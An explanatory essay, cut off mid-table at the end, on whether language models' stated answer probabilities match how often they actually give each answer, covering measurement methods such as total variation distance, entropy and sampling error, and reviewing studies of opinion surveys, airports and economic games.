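# Do language models' stated answer probabilities match how often they give each answer?

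## What can a model's stated probability be about?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. We can find out how often such a model gives each answer to a question by asking it for a probability for each possible answer, or by asking it the same question a hundred times and counting the answers.

A *stated probability* is a number that the model writes in its output as the probability of an answer, and a *stated distribution* is the set of these numbers for all the possible answers to a question. The *sampling frequency* of an answer is the share of repeated, independent runs of the same prompt in which the model gives that answer. The sampling frequencies of all the answers make up the *sampled distribution*. Few studies directly compare the stated distribution with the sampled one. Most compare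 one of the two with the correct answer, the opinions of a group of people, or a distribution that the experimenter chose, and readers can easily mistake their results for evidence about whether the stated and sampled distributions match.

Whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it gives each answer matters to anyone who reads those probabilities as a sign of the model's uncertainty. It also matters to survey researchers who use models in place of human respondents and treat each run as one person's answer. Finally, it matters for software agents that must randomize their choices in the right proportions, for instance when selecting tax returns to audit, because opponents can exploit predictable choices (Foster, 2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*).

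### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a *token probability* for every token in its vocabulary, which is the probability that the token comes next. The software around the model then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the draw as a weighted lottery. If the model is asked who directed *Fight Club*, the first draw may yield "David". The software adds "David" to the input, and the next draw may yield "Fincher".

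A setting called *temperature* changes the token probabilities before a token is drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 change to about 0.94 and 0.06, a *sharper* distribution, meaning one more concentrated on a few answers. At a temperature of 2, they change to about 0.67 and 0.33, a *flatter*, or more evenly spread, distribution. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token. In theory every run should then give the same answer, but according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercially served models still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such variation to the number and type of processors and how many requests they handle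 at once. These affect rounding, and a tiny rounding difference early in a long answer can change everything after it.

Measuring how often a model gives each answer requires independent runs. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit in separate conversations, and it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When they repeated the request within one conversation, so that the earlier answers were part of the input, each digit came up about 10% of the time. The wording also has to stay fixed. In one two-choice game, Foster found that Google's Gemma 4 picked whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Half of the prompts listed the options in the opposite order, so the pooled replies split evenly between the two options, although the answer never varied for any single prompt.

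When the answer is a single letter, researchers often read the token probabilities instead of counting answers over repeated runs. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) checks this shortcut on multiple-choice survey questions and reports close agreement with repeated runs, but warns that the result may not carry over to open-ended answers. The shortcut is harder to use there because the same answer can be written in different tokens, such as "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher", and because a model that writes out its reasoning first samples hundreds of tokens before the answer, any of which may change it.

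A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing a web page of quiz questions. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions, by imitating good responses or by learning from human preferences or rewards. Nearly all models the public uses are instruction-tuned.

### Four meanings of one number

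Suppose we ask a model "Which European city receives the most foreign visitors?" 100 times, and it answers "Paris" in 90 runs and "London" in the other 10. If we then ask the model for a probability for "Paris", we could mean at least four things. The table gives an invented but sensible reply to each.

| What the probability refers to | The request | The reply | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
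| "Paris" is correct | "How likely is it that Paris is the right answer?" | 60% | The share of correct answers among all those with a stated 60%, over many questions |
| The model would answer "Paris" again | "In 100 fresh runs, how often would you answer Paris?" | 90% | The sampling frequency of "Paris" |
| People would answer "Paris" | "What share of British adults would say Paris?" | 75% | A survey of British adults |
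| The prompt prescribes "Paris" | "Answer Paris with probability 50%, otherwise London. What is the probability of Paris?" | 50% | The prescribed 50% |

None of these replies contradicts another. For example, a model can answer "Paris" in 90 of 100 runs and state a 60% chance that the answer is correct, because it can give its best candidate nearly every time while assigning that candidate only a modest probability. Similarly, a doctor may give every patient with a certain rash the same diagnosis and expect to be wrong in four cases out of ten.

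A model's stated probability that an answer is correct can also be higher than the frequency with which it gives that answer. A model asked to name any prime number below 100 may answer 7 in a fifth of its runs and put the chance that 7 is correct at 99%. Sampling frequencies always add up to 1, but probabilities of being correct do so only when exactly one answer is right.

A probability of being correct also needs different evidence from the rest. A single question can't show whether 60% was a good figure, because an answer such as "Paris" is either right or wrong. The usual standard is *calibration*: of all the answers to which a model assigns 60%, about 60% should be correct. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this is confused with another comparison, between a model's probabilities and the share of people who choose each answer,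 which can be made for a single question. The paper quotes published explanations of calibration that fit either reading, and asks whether an even spread over the answers would then mean that all of them are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. Some experimenters remove the ambiguity in the prompt. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and adds that each reflects the probability that the answer is correct.

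A model can make the same mistake every time, so the probability that it would repeat an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and generated three further answers to each question. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three further answers matched the wrong one. The other made eight errors, and this happened in two of them. These numbers are small, but they are enough to show that models do repeat wrong answers. A model's forecast of its own answers is a *self-prediction*, and whether models can make one is a separate question from whether their answers are correct. *SelfReflect* (2025) sets this task in words instead of numbers, requiring the model to write a summary of all the answers it might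 give and indicate which are most likely.

What a group of people would say can differ from both. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a survey of American adults in which about 10% believed the Earth is flat. That 10% is a good estimate of the share of the population that would answer "flat", but an absurd probability that the Earth is flat. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, treat a stated distribution of a group's opinions as the model's knowledge of that group, and the token probabilities over the answer letters as its behavior. They asked three models about the opinions of people in particular countries, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. On average, the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of the questions. Part of this difference may come from the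 prompts, because to measure behavior they asked the model to respond as a typical member of the group, who would have one opinion rather than a spread of them.

When the prompt prescribes a distribution, the target is less open to doubt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to produce A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate runs, it answered A every time. When they asked for the distribution instead, it correctly wrote 0.7 and 0.3, so the mismatch is a failure to sample as the prompt asked. This doesn't show that the model misjudged its own behavior, because they didn't ask it how often it would actually answer A.

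### Early work on probabilities in words

Early studies of calibration relied on token probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) objected that these measure uncertainty about tokens, and so about how a claim is worded, while users want a measure of uncertainty about the claim itself. If a true statement has twenty natural wordings, each may have a low probability.

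"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" distinguishes three estimates of the chance that an answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is correct. The "answer logit" is the token probability of the answer, adjusted for length. For the "indirect logit", the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the token probability of "True". The "verbalized probability" is a stated probability, a figure or word such as "61%" or "medium" that the model writes after its answer. Only the verbalized probability is available for every model that writes text, since the other two require access to token probabilities.

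Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state probabilities because it did not state good ones without training. They took 21 kinds of arithmetic task at various levels of difficulty, drew 100 questions from each level, and recorded the share that GPT-3 answered correctly. They then trained the model to state that share as its confidence for every question at that level, using only addition and subtraction. The stated probabilities did better than the model's logits on test questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number, where token probabilities are spread across those answers. Their mean squared error (the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, on a scale where 100 is the worst) was 22.0, against 37.4 for the answer logit and 33.7 for the indirect logit. On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities did worse, with an error of 15.5 against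 10.4 for the answer logit and 11.7 for the indirect logit.

The design also allows a stated probability to differ widely from a sampling frequency, because nothing in the training connected the number GPT-3 wrote with how often it would repeat the answer. GPT-3 always gave its most likely answer, so repeated runs would have returned the same answer practically every time. Yet one of the examples pairs the correct answer to a rounding problem with a confidence of 19%, because GPT-3 got most problems at that level wrong.

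### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

Wagner and Abend argue that we should expect such gaps because language models are now used for two tasks with different ideal outputs. *Estimating a distribution* means using samples to approximate the probability that a source produces each output. A perfect estimator reproduces the source's frequencies. *Predicting a response* means returning a single output for each input, and is judged by how often that output is right.

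Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. If a model is completing a sentence about the toss, its token probabilities reflect how people write about coins, including any tendency to write "heads" more often than the coin warrants. If the prompt asks for a guess about an unseen toss, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right in 70% of cases. A model that answered "heads" in only 70% of its runs would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If the prompt asks for the probability of heads, the right output is "70%". Wagner and Abend call this last task *second-order prediction*. The output is itself a distribution, so optimizing only for accuracy creates no incentive to distort it.

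The two tasks correspond roughly to the stages of training. Training a base model is distribution estimation, with human text as the source. Training it to imitate good responses uses the same mathematics, but the writers of those responses were trying to give the best answer, so the source itself consists of predictions. Reward-based training scores single outputs, and a model gets the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which preserves some of the spread. On this account, an instruction-tuned model should have sharper sampled distributions than its base model, and any study that treats its token probabilities as its confidence will find it overconfident. Wagner and Abend call that conclusion a "category error".

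Researchers commonly infer a model's confidence from how often it gives an answer. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, for example, they infer a confidence of around 95%. Keeling and Street, who describe this practice, doubt that such methods reliably detect a model's degree of belief, if it has one. The coin example also counts against the practice, since it suggests that a model with 55% confidence could name Fincher just as often.

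The argument is sound for a model that has learned only to maximize accuracy, but real models only partly fit that description. Their sampled answers still carry some information about correctness. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, which compared pairs of correct and wrong answers, the correct answer had more agreement from the further samples in 77% of pairs for one model and 79% for the other, counting ties as half (chance is 50%). The correct answer had the higher stated probability much more often, in 96% and 94% of pairs. Wagner and Abend grant that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too, but they attribute this to shortcomings in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training can reduce without changing the objective.

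Accuracy is also the wrong goal for some uses. Wagner and Abend would rather have a model describe the split of opinion about the Earth's shape in one answer than say the Earth is flat in one of every ten conversations. That is surely right for a member of the public with a question. But a single descriptive answer doesn't work for a researcher who needs a separate answer from each simulated respondent. It also doesn't work for an agent that has to choose one action now, unless the agent states its distribution and a random number generator makes the draw. And a wrong self-prediction is still an error, even if Wagner and Abend are right. If a model writes that it would answer "Paris" in 60 of 100 fresh runs and then does so in 90, the forecast was off by 30 percentage points, whatever its training rewarded.

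## How is the gap measured?

If a question has two possible answers, the stated and sampled probabilities differ by the same amount for both, so one number describes the gap. With three or more answers, the size of the difference can vary from answer to answer, and researchers have to combine the differences into one number.

Suppose a model must answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to a survey question about whether shops should close on Sundays. When we ask how often it would give each answer, it states 60%, 30% and 10%. We also ask it the survey question 100 times, and it answers "agree" 92 times, "neutral" 7 times and "disagree" once.

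### The procedure

1. Write one prompt that asks the question and another that asks for the probability of each answer. Keep the question, the answer options and any background the same in both, and fix the model, the temperature and the other settings.
2. Send the second prompt once and record the stated distribution.
3. Send the first prompt N times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Group the replies that mean the same thing and count each group.
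5. List every answer that appears on either side, enter zero where one side lacks it, and compare the two distributions.

The last three steps follow *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026), which uses them to compare a model's answers before and after a change of prompt. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) includes a pilot study that measured both stated probabilities and answer frequencies for one question. The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for a traveler leaving Indianapolis, repeated this 300 times, and separately asked the model to spread probabilities over a list of 300 airports. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 runs named Chicago O'Hare, while the stated probabilities covered 35 airports. Those probabilities described a traveler's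 preferences rather than the model's own future answers, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model failed to predict itself.

The two prompts cannot be identical, and the difference between them may change the answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever. When allowed to reply with a ranked list, the model generally put *The Dark Side of the Moon* third or fourth. When it had to name a single album, it chose that album in 82% to 90% of runs, depending on the temperature.

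Stated probabilities may also need rescaling. According to earlier work that *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews, the confidences that models give for several candidate answers often add up to more than 100%. If our model had stated 72%, 36% and 12%, we would divide each by 1.2 to get 60%, 30% and 10%. Rescaling is reasonable when the model is forecasting its own replies, but not when it is stating how likely each answer is to be correct and several answers can be right.

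Within a single conversation, a model can give each answer at the right frequency without choosing independently each time. Foster told Gemma 4 to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed it the record of its choices. All 48 sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of them.

Grouping replies by answer requires judgment. In another of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's tests, the model had to classify a borrower whose debt payments took up 40% of income, which the rules in the prompt defined as medium risk. Some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. Counting the first classification would therefore record errors, even though every reply's final classification was correct. Experimenters must also decide how to treat refusals and garbled replies. Arabi, Smith and Yadav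 (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, exclude these from the sampled distribution when evaluating a model and report their share separately. For longer free text, where replies rarely repeat, researchers can use the *SelfReflect* score to assess a written summary of the answers instead.

### Four measures

*Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences. In our example, the differences are 0.32, 0.23 and 0.09, so TV is 0.32. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. As *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains, TV is also the smallest share of probability we would have to move between answers to make the two distributions match. TV doesn't show which distribution is sharper, and moving probability from "agree" to "neutral" counts the same as moving it from "agree" to "disagree".

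*Wasserstein distance* multiplies each share of probability by the distance it moves and adds up the results. To turn the sampled distribution into the stated one, we move 0.23 from "agree" to "neutral", which is one step, and 0.09 from "agree" to "disagree", which is two. The distance is 0.23 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.41 steps. Adding up the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities at each step of the scale gives the same figure. The measure assumes that all steps are equally long, and it makes no sense for answers without an order, such as cities.

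Researchers often divide the Wasserstein distance by its maximum (here 2) and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. Our example scores about 0.80, which sounds better than a TV of 0.32. Flat distributions score well because an even spread is never very far from any other distribution. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their survey answers matched the stated distributions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The researchers attribute this to the nearly even spread of Mongolian opinion.

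*Normalized entropy* measures the spread of a single distribution. For K possible answers with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p, divided by log K. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely. In our example, the stated distribution has a normalized entropy of 0.82 and the sampled one 0.28, so the sampled distribution is much sharper. But entropy ignores which answers are likely. It also depends on K, so both distributions must use the same list of options. Adding a fourth option that the model never states or chooses would lower the two values to 0.65 and 0.22.

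The simplest measure is whether the two distributions have the same *most likely answer*. In our example they do, so this measure shows no gap. But distributions of 51/49 and 49/51 have different most likely answers, although their TV is only 0.02.

The next table compares the stated 60/30/10 with our sampled distribution and three invented alternatives. The first three rows have the same TV.

| Sampled distribution (agree/neutral/disagree) | TV | Wasserstein distance | Normalized entropy (stated: 0.82) | Same most likely answer? |
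|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92/7/1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 28/62/10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.80 | No |
| 28/30/42 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.98 | No |
| 10/30/60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 | No |

Some papers use *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, it also runs from 0 to 1. For our example it is 0.11, but its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.33, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

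Many studies report only how far the stated and sampled distributions each lie from some third distribution. If those distances are measured in TV, the triangle inequality limits the gap between stated and sampled to at least their difference and at most their sum. On five tasks with prescribed distributions, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's sampled distributions had a mean TV of 0.52 from the target and its stated ones 0.03, so the mean gap was between 0.49 and 0.55. The limits are much looser when neither distribution is close to the target. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o's pooled answers in the role of 100 different people had a mean TV of 0.46 from the survey results and its stated distributions 0.22, so the mean gap could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.68.

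### Is the difference only one of sharpness?

A sampled distribution might be just a sharpened copy of the stated one, like the copy a lower temperature produces. If so, raising each probability in 60/30/10 to the same power and rescaling would give 92/7/1.

The stated probability of "agree" is 2 times that of "neutral", while its sampled frequency is about 13 times as high. Raising 2 to a power of about 3.7 gives 13. "Agree" has 6 times the stated probability of "disagree" and 92 times its sampled frequency, which requires a power of only about 2.5. No single power fits both ratios, since a power of 3.7 would give "disagree" a probability of about 0.1% instead of the sampled 1%. If the sampled frequencies are accurate, the gap in our example is not only a difference in sharpness, and no temperature setting would remove it. But this conclusion depends on a single "disagree" in 100 runs.

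### How many runs are enough?

Sampling frequencies vary by chance. The standard error of a frequency is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability and N is the number of replies. For p = 0.6 and N = 100, that is about 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice as large. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies. Foster gives margins of 9 points for 120 replies and 4.5 points for 480 when the probability is near one half.

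Rare answers are harder to measure. An answer with a probability of 3% fails to appear in 100 runs about 5% of the time, so an answer that never appears could still have a probability of nearly 3%. A single occurrence is also weak evidence. If "disagree" had the 0.1% probability that simple sharpening predicts, it would appear at least once in about 11% of 100-run experiments, so the one occurrence in our example doesn't rule out simple sharpening. Ten occurrences in 1,000 runs would rule it out.

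Chance also makes the total gap look larger than it is. If a model sampled exactly from a stated distribution of 60/30/10, its TV from that distribution after 100 runs would still average about 0.05. With 100 equally likely answers, the average would be about 0.37, and about 37 of the answers would never appear. The sampled distribution would look sharper than the stated one even though the model sampled from the stated one exactly.

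Arabi and colleagues therefore report *excess TV*, the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of runs. In our example it is about 0.27. An excess TV near 0 means the model samples about as well as a perfect sampler. But the subtraction overcorrects when the gap is large, because chance errors then lower the measured TV about as often as they raise it. For our example, the uncorrected 0.32 is the better estimate. Studies of self-prediction handle the same problem with a noise ceiling, the average score a perfect forecast would get.

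### Variation between statements and prompts

A stated number is generated text, so it can change from one call to the next. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks for the model's confidence and reads the probability of every possible reply from "0%" to "100%". Huang and colleagues' main experiment collected up to 20 stated distributions per prompt, and the five most likely airports were the same in 36 of 74 pairs of calls. *I-CALM* (2026) made ten calls per question even at a temperature of 0 and took the median stated confidence.

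Averaging several stated distributions reduces this noise but also makes the result flatter. Suppose a model states 90/5/5 in one call and 30/55/15 in another, which average to 60/30/10. The two statements have normalized entropies of 0.36 and 0.89, or 0.62 on average, but the averaged distribution has a normalized entropy of 0.82. This flattening can bias a comparison between models if statements are averaged for some models and not others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares stated distributions with human survey answers, took one statement from each instruction-tuned model but averaged several from each base model. It is safer to compute the gap for each statement separately and then average the gaps.

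Prompt wording also affects models' confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same fixed answers using equivalent prompts, the models' confidence in those answers changed by 4 to 8 points on average.

The order and labels of the options can have much larger effects on the sampled answers. When Alibaba's Qwen3.8 played Foster's two-choice game without reasoning, it chose an option 29 percentage points less often when the option was labeled J than when it was labeled F. Pooling replies from different versions of the prompt can hide such effects, as it did for Gemma 4. When Foster told Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose a named letter with a probability of 50%, it chose that letter in 35% of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 67% when the prompt listed it second. TV from the target was 0.15 and 0.17 for the two orders, but only 0.01 for the pooled replies. Experimenters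 should therefore compare the distributions for each version of the prompt before pooling them.

### When can token probabilities replace repeated runs?

Reading token probabilities removes the sampling error and takes far less compute than running the model hundreds of times. According to *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), this works only when the temperature is 1 and nothing else alters the probabilities before sampling.

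Many systems alter the token probabilities before sampling. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), *top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 in its reasoning mode as a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95, applied in that order. If our three answers had token probabilities of 92%, 7% and 1%, the temperature would change them to about 98.6%, 1.3% and 0.1%. Because "agree" alone would then exceed 95%, top-p sampling would remove the other two answers, and every run would return "agree". Companies don't always disclose the settings for their commercial models, and when they don't, the only way to measure how often users get each answer is to run the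 model repeatedly.

The answer should also be a single token. For a longer answer, we have to multiply the probabilities of its tokens and then add up the results for every wording that counts as the same answer. This is feasible when there are few possible answers. Arabi and colleagues did it for 27 prescribed distributions with at most 12 outcomes each. They found, with no sampling error, a median total variation distance of 0.37 between a small Qwen model's distributions and the prescribed ones. Huang and colleagues estimated that computing one distribution over 300 airport codes would take between 300 and 900 passes through the model. Many providers also reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens.

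Even on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer letters can mislead if the model doesn't begin its reply with a letter. An instruction-tuned model may open with "I think" or a refusal. An experimenter who reads only the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" at the first token, and rescales them to add up to 1, may be describing replies that the model hardly ever gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust to changes in the prompt. Experimenters can check for this problem by adding up the unscaled probabilities of the valid letters. If they total only 5%, the rescaled figures describe one run in twenty.

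Combining the two methods in one study also makes models harder to compare. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses first-token probabilities for answers on a seven-point scale, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it uses answer frequencies from 20 runs instead. With 20 runs, no frequency between 0 and 5% can be recorded, and an answer with a probability of 14% has about a one in twenty chance of never appearing. This difference in method could account for part of any difference in entropy between Claude and the other models.

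Token probabilities fail in a different way when a model reasons before it answers. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of an answer as the sum, over every possible piece of reasoning, of the probability of that reasoning times the probability of the answer given that reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "agree" 92% of the time, and the model is nearly certain of its answer once it has finished reasoning. The token probabilities at the end of a single run will then show nearly 100% for whichever answer that run reached, not 92% for "agree". *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probability of each answer given the reasoning so far, which is useful for studying a single run but doesn't show how often the model gives each answer across runs.

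Switching the reasoning off may change how the model answers, so it doesn't solve the problem. In Foster's task with unequal prescribed probabilities, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely option in 1,450 of 3,840 replies when it answered immediately and in 46 of 3,840 when it reasoned first.

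## When a model spreads probability over several options, is the result flatter than its answers?

A model's stated distribution is usually flatter than the distribution of its own answers. Questions about opinions and preferences have no correct answer, so researchers ask the model how a group of people would divide among the options. It typically spreads probability over several options, while its own answers concentrate on one or two. The size of the difference is harder to determine, because most of these studies compare the two distributions with people's responses and not with each other.

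### Opinion surveys

Liu and colleagues measured the spread of both distributions for six instruction-tuned models. They used 100 contested questions from American opinion polls, the 100 questions on which countries disagreed most in two international surveys, and 235 books that American readers had rated by how likely they were to read them. For each question, they wrote two prompts about a group, such as Republicans. In the first, they told the model to simulate an answer from the group and reply with a single letter, then recorded the letters' token probabilities. In the second, they asked what percentage of the group would choose each option.

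The average normalized entropy was 0.85 for the stated distributions, 0.75 for the survey respondents and 0.32 for the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues also ran three of the models on the World Values Survey without naming any group. The table shows the average normalized entropies.

| | Token probabilities | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.83 |
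| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The respondents' average was 0.77. The spread of the token probabilities varies threefold across models, while the spread of the stated distributions hardly varies. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on how strongly a model favors one answer.

These figures come from token probabilities rather than counted answers, but that matters less here than it often does because the prompt required a one-letter reply and included five examples of one. I am more concerned about a possible bias in the stated distributions. The prompt for those also began with five examples, each with percentages spread over the options. It included an instruction not to copy those percentages, but the examples may still have encouraged the model to spread its own.

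The most likely answer also differed between the two distributions on 37% of the World Values Survey questions, as mentioned earlier, and 28% of the time on the other three sets of questions. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers, so no temperature could turn one distribution into the other on these questions. Some of these differences may be trivial, though, because the top answer in a nearly flat stated distribution may lead by only a percentage point or two.

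The stated distribution was no better at finding the most popular answer. Liu and colleagues scored each distribution's most likely answer by how close it was to the respondents' favorite on the answer scale, with 1 for an exact match. Both distributions scored 0.79, averaged over the three models. The stated distributions therefore resembled the survey results more closely because they were spread out.

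### The same simulated person, asked fifty times

Jang and colleagues counted GPT-4o's actual answers to 100 five-point questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American polls. GPT-4o answered each question once in the role of each of 100 people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 20 of the questions and five of the people, the researchers repeated each call 50 times at a temperature of 1.

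In 57 of these 100 combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were the same. Even an answer with a 94% probability would come up 50 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so these sampled distributions must be very sharp. In 80 of the 100 combinations, one answer came up in more than 90% of the calls. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum.

That alone doesn't have to make a simulated survey inaccurate. If 60 of the 100 people always agree and 40 always disagree, the pooled answers split 60/40, just as a real poll might. But different simulated people also gave the same answer as each other, and on six questions in a subset of 50, all of them did. Correcting the mix of people didn't help. When the researchers drew the descriptions from the actual respondents to each question, the mean TV from the poll results was 0.48, compared with 0.46 before.

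To get the stated distributions, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o once per question how the whole population would answer, without describing a person. These distributions had a mean TV of only 0.22 from the polls. Even on the 25 questions where they were least accurate, they were closer to the polls than the pooled answers were, with a TV of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

For two small open models, the mean total variation distance between the pooled answers and the model's own description of the population was 0.51 (Qwen3 8B) and 0.56 (Qwen2.5 7B). Chance explains little of this, because the average distance between 100 draws and the five-option distribution they came from is at most about 0.08. But the comparison changes more than the form of the answer, because only one of the two prompts describes a person.

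The researchers then varied the prompt from call to call. They put the answer options in one of four orders, used one of three phrasings of the question, and placed the description of the person in one of three positions. The distance between the pooled answers and the model's description fell to 0.29 for Qwen3 and 0.38 for Qwen2.5. For GPT-4o, the same variations reduced the distance to the polls from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

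Almost any added spread would bring a collapsed set of answers closer to a flat description, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new variation was more than noise. The pooled answers were closer to the model's description than to an even spread, with distances of 0.29 and 0.36 for Qwen3. This is weak evidence, because a sharp distribution with the right favorite would also pass this test after some random blurring. Their comparison of simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans is stronger evidence. After the change, the differences between the two groups tracked the real differences better, with a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.57. They pointed in the right direction on 76% of questions instead of 64%, though with 25 questions that is a gain of only three.

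Even if the variation is meaningful, it comes from pooling answers to many prompts, which can hide that the model gives the same answer every time it sees a given prompt, as happened with Gemma 4. The experiment therefore shows how to get a better pooled estimate, but not that repeated answers to a single prompt match the model's stated probabilities more closely.

### Airports and economic games

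The gap is even wider when there are hundreds of options. In the airport pilot by Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B named Chicago O'Hare every time at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of runs and Chicago Midway in the other 3%, while its stated distributions covered 34 airports. The stated distribution had a normalized entropy of 0.52 and the sampled one 0.02, where 1 means an even spread over all 300 airports.

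At the lower temperature, the model chose O'Hare every time but stated a probability of about 18% for it. We can infer that figure from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which was 0.64. When one distribution puts everything on a single answer, the divergence depends only on the probability that the other gives to that answer. A stated probability of 18% makes the TV about 0.82.

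The comparison averaged about 20 stated distributions for each temperature, which may account for part of the spread. In the main experiment for Indianapolis, 20 stated distributions together covered 32 airports, while a single distribution covered 19, which is still far more than one airport.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, extend the comparison to economic games and personality questionnaires. They collected a model's answers one at a time, usually giving it facts about a particular person, and compared the pooled answers with records of real people. For the general-purpose models that led their rankings, the standard deviation of the answers was only 53% to 70% of the human figure.

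Results from the Dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger, suggest how extreme the repetition can be. The models received only the rules, so the 200 runs measure a sampled distribution in the strict sense. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had exactly the same Wasserstein distance from the human players, 25.8 on a 100-point scale. The most likely explanation is that all nine gave the same amount in almost every run.

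Seventeen of the models also stated a distribution for the whole population. In single-round games like this one, all 13 general-purpose models matched people more closely when they described the population than when they played. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the closest descriptions, with an average distance of 5.4, compared with 21.3 for its moves. But when the task was to give people's ages, 11 of the 13 did worse when they described the population.

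Centaur, a Llama model trained further on data from psychology experiments, reverses the usual result. Its pooled answers ranked second for closeness to people, with 93% of the human standard deviation, but its stated distributions ranked last of the 17. On all nine tasks, its stated distributions were further from people's answers than its pooled answers were. Perhaps training on individual human choices taught it to make such choices but not to summarize them. *BehaviorBench* reports that behavior-trained models tend to do better when sampled, but its figures clearly support this only for Centaur. Another such model, Socrates-Llama3-8B-DPO, came closer to people with its stated distributions on six of the nine tasks.

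### Close to people, but how close to the model's own answers?

Researchers have usually judged these methods by comparing the results with people's answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses stated distributions because of an earlier comparison in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025). Liu and colleagues report that, in that comparison, the percentages a model stated matched human opinion better than its token probabilities or a sequence of simulated answers it wrote out.

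Knowing how far a model's statements and its answers each are from people's opinions doesn't determine the gap between the two, even if the model describes opinion well and samples it badly. For GPT-4o, those distances are 0.22 and 0.46, and as we saw, the triangle inequality only places the mean gap between 0.24 and 0.68. An invented survey question with the same distances shows that both ends of that range are possible.

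| | Agree/neutral/disagree | TV from people | TV from sampled | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50/30/20 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Sampled | 96/4/0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Stated, version A | 72/18/10 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
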